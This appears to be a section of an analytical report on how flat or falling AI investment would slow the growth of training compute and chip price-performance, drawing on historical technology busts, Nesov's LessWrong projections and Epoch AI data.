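Shares in makers of communications equipment fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. North American operators cut their capital spending by a further 20% in 2002, to about $53 billion, according to figures from the research firm RHK in Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003*. RHK expected a recovery the following year, but Lightwave's *Telecom-carrier capex on the rise* reported the first worldwide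 increase since the crash only in December 2004. Long-distance, cable and newer operators in North America were still cutting back at that point.

Internet traffic kept growing after the funding collapsed. It had tripled every year at the height of the boom, and by most estimates US traffic still about doubled in both 2001 and 2002. Companies had laid far more fibre than they needed, and they could increase each strand's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. The wholesale price of US internet capacity fell from several hundred dollars a month per megabit per second in 2000 to a little over $100 in 2003 and about $5 in 2010. As a result, YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix's streaming service, which started in 2007, could send video to millions of people cheaply.

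However, steady improvement in ordinary service did not achieve one of the boom's most ambitious goals. Engineers had hoped to build an "all-optical network" that would carry data as light from end to end, without converting it into electrical signals along the way. IEEE ComSoc notes that 27 years later, nobody has built one.

The bust also hit chip makers. Their worldwide sales fell 32%, from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001, and passed the old peak only in 2004. Spending on the machines that make chips fell by more than half in two years, from about $48 billion to $20 billion, and did not set a new record until 2017, even without adjusting for inflation.

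Chips improved quickly despite this. Intel introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years, and each fitted roughly twice as many transistors into the same area. Processors' clock speeds stopped rising in the middle of the decade, but because of heat rather than lack of money. This period is probably the best historical evidence that a technology can make rapid progress for years without growing investment. However, the bubble had raised spending to an unusually high level, and buyers of laptops and then smartphones gave chip makers a reason to keep improving their products.

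Britain's railway mania of the 1840s followed a similar course. Investment in railways reached about 7% of national income in 1847, and share prices fell by around two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Companies never laid about a third of the track that Parliament had approved, but they finished many of the lines already under construction. The network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1844 to 6,000 in 1850 and more than 13,000 in 1870, and passengers and freight customers kept the trains full.

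### Technologies that stagnated

Crewed Moon landings, by contrast, stopped after funding for the Apollo programme fell, and nobody landed on the Moon for at least half a century after December 1972. NASA's share of American federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen below 1% by 1975. Most of the roughly 400,000 people who worked on Apollo at its height moved to other work, and the factories stopped making the giant Saturn V rocket. Satellites and smaller rockets kept improving because they had military and commercial customers, whereas the Saturn V's only customer, NASA, had already achieved its aim of landing people on the Moon.

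Supersonic airliners had more potential buyers but lost almost all of them. The American Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971. The British and French governments paid to develop Concorde, but only their own national airlines flew it, with a combined fleet of 14. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Small improvements would not have made it profitable, so its makers had little reason to keep developing it. Dragon, by contrast, could sell a program that recognised single spoken words while it waited for computers fast enough to handle whole sentences.

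Existing American nuclear plants did well, but the industry became less able to build new ones. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then placed no orders for decades. A Georgia utility finished two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Its contractors had to relearn how to manage such a project, and suppliers had to relearn how to make the parts. South Korea kept building reactors and avoided a similar cost increase. However, lost practice cannot be the whole explanation, because American construction costs were already rising steeply before the orders stopped.

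Even so, American nuclear plants generated about three times as much electricity in 2000 as in 1980. Utilities completed reactors from older orders and learned to run them with much less downtime. An AI industry in a bust might similarly keep getting more out of its existing models and data centres while losing the ability to build much larger ones.

### How AI compares

AI's assets are much less durable than fibre or railway track. Much of the fibre from the late 1990s still works, whereas servers generally last about six years. In a lasting bust, the hyperscalers would spend $1.5 trillion in the six years from 2029 to 2034, less than the roughly $1.7 trillion for 2026 and 2027 combined, so they could not replace all the equipment from the peak years at its original cost.

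Those figures overstate how much would be lost. Companies usually retire servers because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so in a bust they could run the old ones for longer. Data-centre buildings and power connections last for decades, and a future owner could fill them with new chips. Trained models don't wear out. A bankrupt company could sell its models' parameters, and the buyer could start from the best existing system rather than from nothing.

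Keeping skilled people would probably be easier for AI than it was for Apollo, because a few researchers can test a new training method on modest hardware, while building Moon rockets took hundreds of thousands of full-time engineers. The current boom has also trained many more researchers than any earlier one. Roland reports DARPA's estimate that Strategic Computing had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science by 1988, whereas OpenAI alone employed about 3,000 people in 2025. Even if most of today's researchers left the field, a substantial research community would remain.

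Running the largest training projects may be the harder skill to preserve. Only a few companies do it, they publish little about their methods, and nobody can practise it without a great many chips. If those teams broke up for ten years, their successors might have to relearn much of the work, as the builders of the Vogtle nuclear reactors did.

The biggest difference from the AI winters is who pays for the chips. In its latest quarter, Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than half of what the entire chip industry sold in all of 2000, without adjusting for inflation. One of Todd's readers argued that an AI bust would slow AI more than the dot-com bust slowed internet technology, because growing investment drives so much of AI's progress. By contrast, the reader said, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 but had no good way to invest it in its products.

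AI chips take up about half the capacity of TSMC's most advanced factories, and makers of phones and computers use most of the rest. If orders for AI chips fell by three-quarters, as spending does in both bust paths, these factories would lose about 38% of their orders. That is only slightly worse than the 32% fall in world chip sales in 2001, from which the industry recovered in about three years. But if AI's share had grown to 80% before the bust, the factories would lose 60% of their orders, and the remaining customers would have to pay for a much larger share of each new generation of chips.

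## How fast would training compute grow on flat budgets?

If developers stop raising their budgets, their training systems can grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper. Computing power per dollar has recently improved by about 40% a year, while the speed of the largest systems has more than tripled each year. *Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that with growth of only 40% a year, developers would need until about 2050 to repeat the growth of 2022 to 2028.

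### Nesov's calculation

Nesov compared three training systems, the sets of chips a developer can use together to train one model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on Nvidia's A100 chips. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on H100s, which are about three times as fast. For 2026, he used OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which was still under construction. He expected it to hold Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100.

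| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost to build | Compute for one model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | no estimate | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028, on trend | no estimate | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

The last column assumes that each training run takes three and a half months and that the chips do 40% of the work they could do in theory.

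Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Their cost rises from about $4.5 billion in 2024 to $25 billion in 2026, or 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 system barely affordable and thought nobody would pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. An earlier version of his calculation assumed a higher cost for Abilene and arrived at $150 billion and $900 billion, but spending still reached its limit at about the same time.

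Nesov also worked out how quickly computing was getting cheaper. A 2024 system cost about $45,000 for every 10^15 FLOP per second, including buildings and networking. At Abilene the same speed would cost about $22,000. Price-performance therefore improved by a factor of 1.42 a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate at the time of 1.39, and Nesov rounded it to 1.4. (Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3 instead of 3.55, because he measured costs from 2024 but speed from 2022.)

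On a flat budget, growth would fall from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, which is about 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. The speed of the best system would double every two years instead of every seven months.

From GPT-4's system to the projected one in 2028, speed rises about 2,000-fold in six years. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold rise would take

ln 2000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years.

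Starting in 2028, developers would reach that level around 2050. Nesov expected the second rise to improve models less than the first, because developers would have run out of new natural text to train on. He did not think this scenario was especially likely, because it requires that reinforcement learning fail to produce broadly useful new abilities and that no other breakthrough replace it. But he could not confidently rule it out.

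### What if budgets rise slowly?

In the comments, the LessWrong user romeo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that Nesov had overestimated the slowdown. Romeo started from factories instead of budgets, and multiplied the computing power of each square millimetre of chip by the number of square millimetres the factories produce, the share of them one training run uses, and the length of the run.

For the next three years, romeo expected chips to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, production to grow by 1.65 and the share by 1.5. Together these would multiply training compute by about 3.4 a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. In a stall the share would stop rising, but production might still grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and efficiency by 1.2. Training compute would then grow by a factor of 1.56 a year instead of 1.4.

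On flat budgets, companies can buy more chips each year only if chips get cheaper. Prices could fall if Nvidia accepted lower profits. Nesov said that removing chip makers' profits would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save about 2.8 of the 22.6 years. This saving would happen only once. He later estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of a data centre's cost, in which case removing it would save less than a year.

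Nesov accepted that AI budgets would probably not stay exactly flat for decades. To estimate how much they might rise, he looked at the dot-com boom. Its largest projects, by the fibre-network companies Global Crossing and Level 3 Communications, cost about $19–26 billion each in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, a hyperscaler could afford capital spending of about $80 billion a year, three to four times the cost of one of those projects.

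Nesov applied the lower ratio to AI. If the largest projects of the late 2020s cost $140 billion, the largest AI companies of 2050 might have capex of $420 billion a year. A training system could use two years' worth, or $840 billion, which is six times the cost of the 2028 system. A sixfold budget is equivalent to about five years of growth at 1.4 times a year, so he moved his date from 2050 to about 2045.

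The dot-com comparison is weak evidence. It compares a company's spending in one year with the total cost of a project, and it uses 2025, when the AI boom had already raised capex. If it used the four hyperscalers' plans for 2026, which average over $180 billion each, the ratio would be about seven to nine instead of three to four. A year before the boom would probably give a much lower ratio.

Still, both commenters ended up near the same rate. Nesov put annual growth at a factor of 1.1 for investment and 1.4 for price-performance, while romeo put it at 1.3 for chip production and 1.2 for efficiency. Both imply that compute grows about 1.55 times a year and takes 17 years to rise 2,000-fold. But budgets that grow 10% a year multiply fivefold in 17 years, so 1.4 is still the better estimate for a true plateau. Nesov also expected investment to rise unevenly, with a crash in the early 2030s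 followed by faster growth from a lower level.

### How much the growth rate matters

| Growth of training systems per year | What could produce it | Doubling time | Years to grow 2,000-fold | Date, starting in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 times | The boom continues | 7 months | 6 | 2034 |
| 1.55 times | Budgets rise 10% a year, computing gets cheaper as before | 1.6 years | 17 | 2045 |
| 1.4 times | Flat budgets, computing gets cheaper as before | 2.1 years | 23 | about 2050 |
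| 1.2 times | Flat budgets, price-performance improves about half as fast | 3.8 years | 42 | 2070 |
| 1.1 times | Flat budgets, price-performance improves about a quarter as fast | 7.3 years | 80 | 2108 |

Small changes in the growth rate matter more when growth is slow. A fall in annual growth from 1.55x to 1.4x adds about five years, but a fall from 1.2x to 1.1x adds 38. Nesov's calculation therefore depends most on his assumption that price-performance will keep improving by 40% a year. Todd questioned this assumption in the same discussion, because chip companies pay for their research out of sales, which would also stop growing.

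A one-off cut in budgets does much less harm than a lasting fall in the growth rate. Suppose a company cuts its budget for training systems to a fifth and keeps it there, while price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. It gets back to its old computing power in

ln 5 / ln 1.4 ≈ 4.8 years.

From then on, training compute stays 4.8 years behind where it would have been on a flat budget. By the same calculation, the fourfold cut in the two bust paths causes a delay of 4.1 years. If price-performance improved by only 10% a year, though, a fivefold cut would cause a delay of 17 years, so a bust does the most damage if it also slows the improvement of chips.

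### How the figures have held up

Nesov's estimate for 2026, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, was accurate. In its data on the largest sites, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would have the computing power of about a million H100s by November. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that month, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. The computing power of the largest known data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year.

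It is less clear whether anyone has used such a system to train a single model. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov thought a 2026 system could do. Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the details. They also run many jobs in the same data centre, so a site's total computing power is the upper limit on what one training run there can use at a time.

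Epoch AI's newer growth rates are higher than Nesov's. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Part of the difference is that developers have lengthened training runs, whereas Nesov assumed they would stay at three and a half months. The performance per dollar of AI chips has also risen somewhat faster than he assumed, by 49% a year since 2023.

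Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the 49% figure. If a flat budget bought 49% more computing each year, a 2,000-fold rise would take 19 years, or between 15 and 25 years across that interval. However, the estimate covers only three years, and it tracks the price of chips, not of whole data centres. Price-performance hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. For a projection over decades, growth of 1.4 times a year is still a reasonable starting point.

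The projection for 2028 now looks too high. Nesov's system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, while the largest site in Epoch AI's projections, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest planned site by electrical power, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computing equipment by the middle of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Nesov's trend required about 5 gigawatts. He had already written in the comments that 2 gigawatts was more likely in 2028 and that 5-gigawatt sites would probably appear between 2029 and 2031.

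Plans for these sites were more ambitious a year ago. *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power* (2025), a blog's summary of Epoch AI's findings, listed Hyperion and Fairwater at 5 million H100-equivalents each by early 2028 and put Fairwater's total cost at more than $100 billion. By those figures, a dollar would buy about half as much computing at Fairwater as in Nesov's 2028 system.

Lack of money does not seem to be keeping the largest sites below his trend. A system that Nesov considered barely affordable in 2025 would now cost less than the average hyperscaler's annual capex. There are also enough chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than the largest data centre holds. But companies spread their chips over many sites and need a lot of them to serve customers.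 A developer could get past the limits of a single site by training one model across several.

If growth ended in 2028 with Hyperion as the largest system, training compute would have risen about 500-fold since GPT-4 instead of 2,000-fold. Developers on flat budgets would need another four years to reach the compute Nesov projected for 2028, which would move his date of 2050 to about 2055.

His critic's figures are also out of date. According to romeo, AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2025, so AI companies could get more chips by taking capacity from other customers. About half of that production now goes to AI, which leaves much less to take and makes it harder for AI chip output to keep rising through a long stall.

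### What softens the drop

In the first years of a stall, total computing power would grow more than 1.4-fold a year, because most of the chips companies bought during the boom would still work. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose this continues through 2027, budgets stay flat from 2028, and every chip lasts six years. With flat budgets, each year's purchases would add 1.4 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

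Total installed computing then grows by 84% in 2028, 63% in 2029 and 54% in 2030, and its growth doesn't slow to 40% until 2033. Growth stays high at first because companies retire the few slow chips they bought years earlier while adding many fast ones. By 2033 they have almost twice as much computing as they would have had if growth had fallen to 40% immediately, a gain equal to nearly two years of growth at that rate. They can't easily combine all of it into one training system, but they can serve customers with the older chips and use the newest for training.

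Orders placed before the stall would also help compute grow. Epoch AI's projections include planned sites only once construction has started. If companies stopped starting new sites at the end of 2026 but finished and equipped the existing ones, the capacity of the largest site would still grow from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 3.7 million by January 2028. On a flat budget, the same increase would take 2.7 years. But companies could leave some of the buildings empty, as railway companies left approved track unlaid in the 1840s.

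Builders have also become faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Hyperion, about two years later than the current projection. Shorter construction times help during a boom, but they also mean that a spending cut affects the supply of computing sooner.

Nvidia takes years to deliver a new design in large numbers. It introduced its GB200 system in 2024, but according to Nesov, customers didn't get enough for gigawatt-sized sites until 2026. He expected a similar delay for Rubin Ultra, which is due in 2027 but might not reach most buyers until 2029. Buyers could therefore get better chips in the first years of a stall from designs Nvidia had largely paid for already.

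The slowdown in AI progress might come even later. One of Nesov's readers thought that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, the effect would not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to run much larger training projects, so they would still be learning to use the last systems built during the boom.

Developers could also make each training run longer. During the boom, the best system doubles in speed every seven months, so a year-long run ends on outdated equipment. When doubling takes two years, developers have less reason to wait for better chips, and Nesov expected runs to lengthen for this reason. Extending a run from three and a half months to seven doubles its compute, which matches two years of growth at 1.4 times a year. Extending it to a full year matches 3.7 years of growth. Developers have already used some of this gain, since longer runs are one reason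 training compute has grown so fast.

Reusing old sites can also save money. In the comments, Nesov estimated that a 5-gigawatt project would cost $200 billion, including $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. A company that reused its site could spend all $200 billion of its next budget on computing equipment and get about 1.4 times as much, a gain equal to one year of growth in compute.

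Another option is to move computing from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work. If demand stayed flat, a company could serve the same customers a year later with 57% of the computing. A company that had been using half its computing for customers could then give training about 1.4 times as much, equivalent to another year of growth. But customers may use AI more as it gets cheaper, and a company under pressure from investors may prefer the extra revenue to a better model.

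Doubling the length of training runs, reusing sites and moving computing to training would together give a model about four times as much compute, nearly making up for a fivefold budget cut. But a company can take each step only once or up to a limit, so growth would eventually return to the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

By the same estimate, installed computing in the lasting bust grows 42% in 2028 and then about 20% a year until 2033, even though companies spend far less. That assumes price-performance keeps improving by 40% a year after chip makers have lost most of their AI orders. If it stopped improving in 2028, installed computing would start to shrink in 2032 and be below its 2027 level by 2034.

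## Would chip factories keep making computing cheaper?

The projections for flat budgets assume that a dollar will buy about 40% more computing every year. Chip makers have managed something close to that for decades, but their sales, factories and research teams were growing nearly the whole time. Without that growth, computing would probably keep getting cheaper, but the yearly gain could fall by about half in the first ten years of a stall.

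### Where the gains come from

A chip does arithmetic with transistors, tiny electronic switches that a factory prints onto a silicon disc called a wafer. If the factory prints them more densely, the same wafer provides more computing power. Romeo, Nesov's critic, estimated that density has been rising by about 25% a year and that better chip design adds another 10%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2045, Romeo expects density to have risen by only 10–20% a year.

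The industry's own roadmap has slipped too. Its date for reaching a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 8 nanometres has moved from 2028 to 2033, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The essay leaves open whether shrinking had hit a plateau or engineers had found easier improvements to make first.

Some of the easier improvements can happen only once. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations a chip performs per second grew about 20% a year, and that two design changes added to this. Chips gained tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at a time, and they began using shorter numbers. Early AI chips worked with numbers 32 binary digits (bits) long, and the newest can use four. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, but four bits can be halved only twice more, to a single bit that can hold only two values.

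The 49% yearly gain that Epoch AI measured for AI chips doesn't depend on chips using shorter numbers, because its measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it uses. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. That is the same 49% a year over a longer period, but part of the gain came from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked, and can't happen again.

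Memory has improved more slowly than chips' arithmetic speed. To run at full speed, a chip must receive data as fast as it can process it. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years, a growth rate of 19% a year. Designers have made up for this by buying more memory. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

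Advanced packaging joins several chips and their memory into one unit, so data travels faster between them. TSMC already makes packages five times the size of the largest chip its machines can print, and is developing ones nine and 14 times that size. Packaging fell from 19% to 15% of component spending over the same period, but bigger packages mainly make a system faster and don't necessarily make each operation cheaper.

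Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, improves with practice. If a manufacturer raises it from 50% to 90%, the cost of each working chip falls by 44%. Little is then left to gain until the next manufacturing process, when yield starts low again. Manufacturers rarely publish yields, so outsiders can't reliably measure how fast they improve each year.

Lower profits for sellers would be another one-off gain. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price, which implies a price of around $32,000. The part that does the arithmetic makes up less than 15% of the production cost, so even if TSMC made it for free, the saving would be only about 3% of the price.

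Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 74.8% in its latest quarter, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects 71–72% in the next. At 71.5%, Nvidia could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of 43%. But Nvidia's equipment makes up only about 44% of a data centre's cost, according to figures Nesov cited. Halving its price would therefore let a dollar buy about 1.28 times as much computing, the same gain as nine months of progress at 40% a year.

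Some buyers already avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though Epoch AI's figure for the TPU's cost includes only what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Companies earlier in the supply chain also make large profits that could fall. TSMC's gross margin is 66.4%, and the memory maker Samsung forecast in October that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier.

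### The economics of a chip factory

A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion. Most of the money goes to machines, including lithography scanners that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these scanners, and its newest model costs around $400 million. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

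TSMC is building faster than ever. It spent $40.9 billion on capex in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). It plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October call with investors (张, 2026). Construction times vary a lot. TSMC recently decided to add a factory at its existing site in Tainan, Taiwan, and expects it to start production in the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory, which it announced in December 2022, should start production in the third quarter of 2027.

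High fixed costs make it important to keep a chip factory full. Suppose a factory and its machines cost $20 billion, the owner spreads that cost over five years, and the factory can process 30,000 wafers a month. That works out to about $11,000 per wafer at full capacity and $22,000 at half capacity. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives higher utilisation as one reason the company's gross margin rose to 67.7%.

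Chips can get cheaper after a crash because a company that has already paid for a factory usually loses less by selling chips at a low price than by leaving the machines idle. But those low prices would not repay the cost of a new factory, so the company stops building factories.

AI's share of advanced chip production is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI, including networking chips and the processors that manage AI servers, accounts for just under 60% of output from TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027. The term "3-nanometre" now labels a generation of the technology and is no longer a measurement. If AI orders then fell by three-quarters, the factories running that process would lose about 65% of their orders.

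Other customers would take back some of that capacity. Expensive memory has weakened demand for phones, and manufacturers have given the spare wafers to AI. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a calculation that a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would be enough to make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips. If AI companies bought less memory, phones would get cheaper and phone makers would need those wafers again.

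TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how much business would remain without AI. High-performance computing supplied 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57% a year earlier, while smartphones fell from 30% to 21%, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. Without high-performance computing, TSMC would still take in about $60 billion a year from phones, cars and other devices. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out that high-performance computing is a broader category than AI. It includes processors for PCs, for example, so TSMC's revenue without AI would probably be higher than $60 billion.

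TSMC's revenue in 2021 was about $57 billion. It spent $30 billion on capital investment that year and began 3-nanometre production the next. Phone sales had largely paid for this progress, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple alone had prompted suppliers to invest more than $300 billion over a decade. So customers outside AI could pay for continued progress, but probably at a slower pace, because each new generation of factories costs more than the last.

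### Would chip research slow down?

Nesov and Todd disagree about how a stall would affect the 40% rate. Nesov says the trend has continued even though nobody could reliably predict what would sustain it next. Todd thought the gains might fall almost to zero, because they have depended on research budgets that grow with chip sales.

Computing has been getting cheaper for a long time. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar bought in ordinary processors doubled every 2.3 years, or rose 35% a year. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors available at a given price doubles about every two years. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* argues that this growth has stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure. Nesov agreed that the number of transistors on a single chip had mostly stopped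 growing, but he thought gains elsewhere in the data centre could keep lowering the cost of computing. Romeo thought transistor density was still rising, but more slowly.

The best evidence for Todd's view comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept rising by about 35% a year only because research effort grew by about 7% a year.

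These numbers also allow a test of how much progress would slow if research stopped growing. An ideas-production function gives the rate of new discoveries from research inputs and from what people already know. A simple version for chips is:

growth rate of price-performance = a × research effort ÷ (price-performance)^β

where a is a constant and β measures how much harder further gains become as chips improve. Effort had to grow 7% a year to keep density growing 35% a year, so β is about 7/35, or 0.2. If the same relationship holds for price-performance, and research effort stays flat from a year when gains are 40%, then after t years price-performance has multiplied by

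(1 + 0.2 × 0.336 × t)^5

where 0.336 is the natural logarithm of 1.4. The table compares this with other paths for research.

| Research effort on chips | Yearly gain at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years to a 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 7% a year | 40% | 40% | 40% | 23 |
| Grows 3% a year | 40% | 29% | 24% | 32 |
| Stays flat | 40% | 22% | 15% | 53 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 18% | 13% | 11% | 106 |

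By this calculation, Todd was right to expect a slowdown, but hardware gains would shrink gradually rather than fall close to zero, because the researchers already working on chips would keep making discoveries. But if chip research stayed flat from 2028, Nesov's 2,000-fold rise would finish around 2081 instead of 2050. The weakest assumption is that price-performance follows the same pattern as transistor density, since price-performance also depends on design, memory and competition.

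Chip companies could afford to keep research spending at its current level through a plateau, and perhaps through a bust, though shareholders might still demand cuts. TSMC's operating expenses, which include research, were about $3.6 billion in the third quarter, and it still made an operating profit of $27 billion. If NVIDIA's revenue fell by three-quarters and a price war cut its gross margin to 40%, it would have $11.6 billion left after production costs, enough to cover its current operating expenses of $9.2 billion.

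Equipment makers are more exposed, because they sell most of their machines to companies that are expanding. ASML spent about 15% of its sales on research in 2024. If sales fell by 60%, spending the same amount on research would use nearly 40% of its sales and most of its gross profit. A fall of this size is plausible, because spending on chip-making machines fell much more than chip sales in the slump after 2000.

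Research from the boom would also keep improving chips after spending stopped growing. Nesov argued that chip technology takes so many years to develop that the spending of 2022 to 2030 has not yet had its full effect. TSMC's plans support his argument. The company expects to begin mass production in 2028 with A14, the successor to its current 2-nanometre process, and to adopt ASML's newest scanners in 2030. If the boom ended in 2028, companies would already have done most of the research for the next few years of improvements.

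A different argument links progress to production instead of research. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the cost per unit by a fixed percentage, because workers and managers learn from experience. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average fall of 20% per doubling for memory chips. At that rate, if annual output grows 30% a year, cumulative output doubles every 2.6 years and the cost falls about 8% a year. If annual output then stays flat, the next doubling takes 4.3 years and the one after that nearly nine, so the yearly fall in cost shrinks to 5% and then 2.5%.

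This is a small part of a 40% yearly gain, so most of the progress must come from new designs and processes. Irwin and Klenow also found that little of what manufacturers learned by making one generation of memory chips carried over to the next. A plateau would therefore do more damage by slowing research than by reducing practice in the factory.

Past data can't settle how much each cause matters. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, but a formula based only on the passage of time did almost as well, because production had usually grown at a steady rate. Chip research has grown steadily too, so explanations based on production, time or research all fit the history. Their forecasts would clearly differ only after a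 long stall, which the chip industry has never had.

### Cheap chips and cancelled factories

A bust would leave the industry with too many chips. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, expects chip makers to suffer quickly if their biggest customers slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Nvidia's promises to buy from suppliers would add to the surplus. Tom's Hardware reports that the latest rise in these commitments came mainly from multiyear memory contracts, so Nvidia would have to take memory it no longer needed or pay suppliers to cancel.

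Graphics cards went through a smaller glut in 2022. The cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped relying on them that September, and people who had used them to earn coins sold them second-hand. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell by about half from a year earlier, partly because of this and partly because shops were overstocked.

Small laboratories would gain the most from used AI chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If a university could buy a used one for $3,000 and run it for another five years, it would pay $6,000 instead of $33,000 and get about five and a half times as much computing per dollar. These figures leave out servers and cooling. Newer chips are harder to reuse because Nvidia sells many of them in racks of 72. Each rack needs liquid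 cooling and about as much electricity as 100 American homes, so most small laboratories would have to rent time on one.

Manufacturers respond to a glut by investing less. SK Hynix decided in 2022 to cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and by 2026 memory was scarce and expensive. Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory complex in Germany in 2025 because it didn't have enough customers. In the bust with recovery, chips would be very cheap for the first few years. They would become scarce when orders returned, because new factories take two to five years to build.

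TSMC has become more exposed to this cycle. It used to stop expanding a process once it had reached its target capacity, but it is now building three more factories for the 3-nanometre process. It sends its own teams to American data-centre sites to check that construction and power supplies are on schedule, which helps it judge whether customers can use its chips but not whether they will profit from them. It can also move some production between generations of chips, which would help it survive a bust but would give it little reason to build more factories.

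### Physical limits

A transistor has to be made of atoms, so engineers can't shrink it forever. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably end by the time a transistor's key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, only a few atoms across. Energy also limits how cheap computing can get, because even if chips cost nothing, their owners would still have to pay for electricity.

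Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient today's kind of chip, known as CMOS, could become. They calculated the energy needed to switch a chip's transistors and to charge the wires between them. The energy for a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, so shorter wires and lower voltages save energy. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become at most about 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

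The energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2038, with a range of 2033 to 2043. Efficiency could therefore stop improving in the middle of a long stall, even if chip companies had all the research money they wanted.

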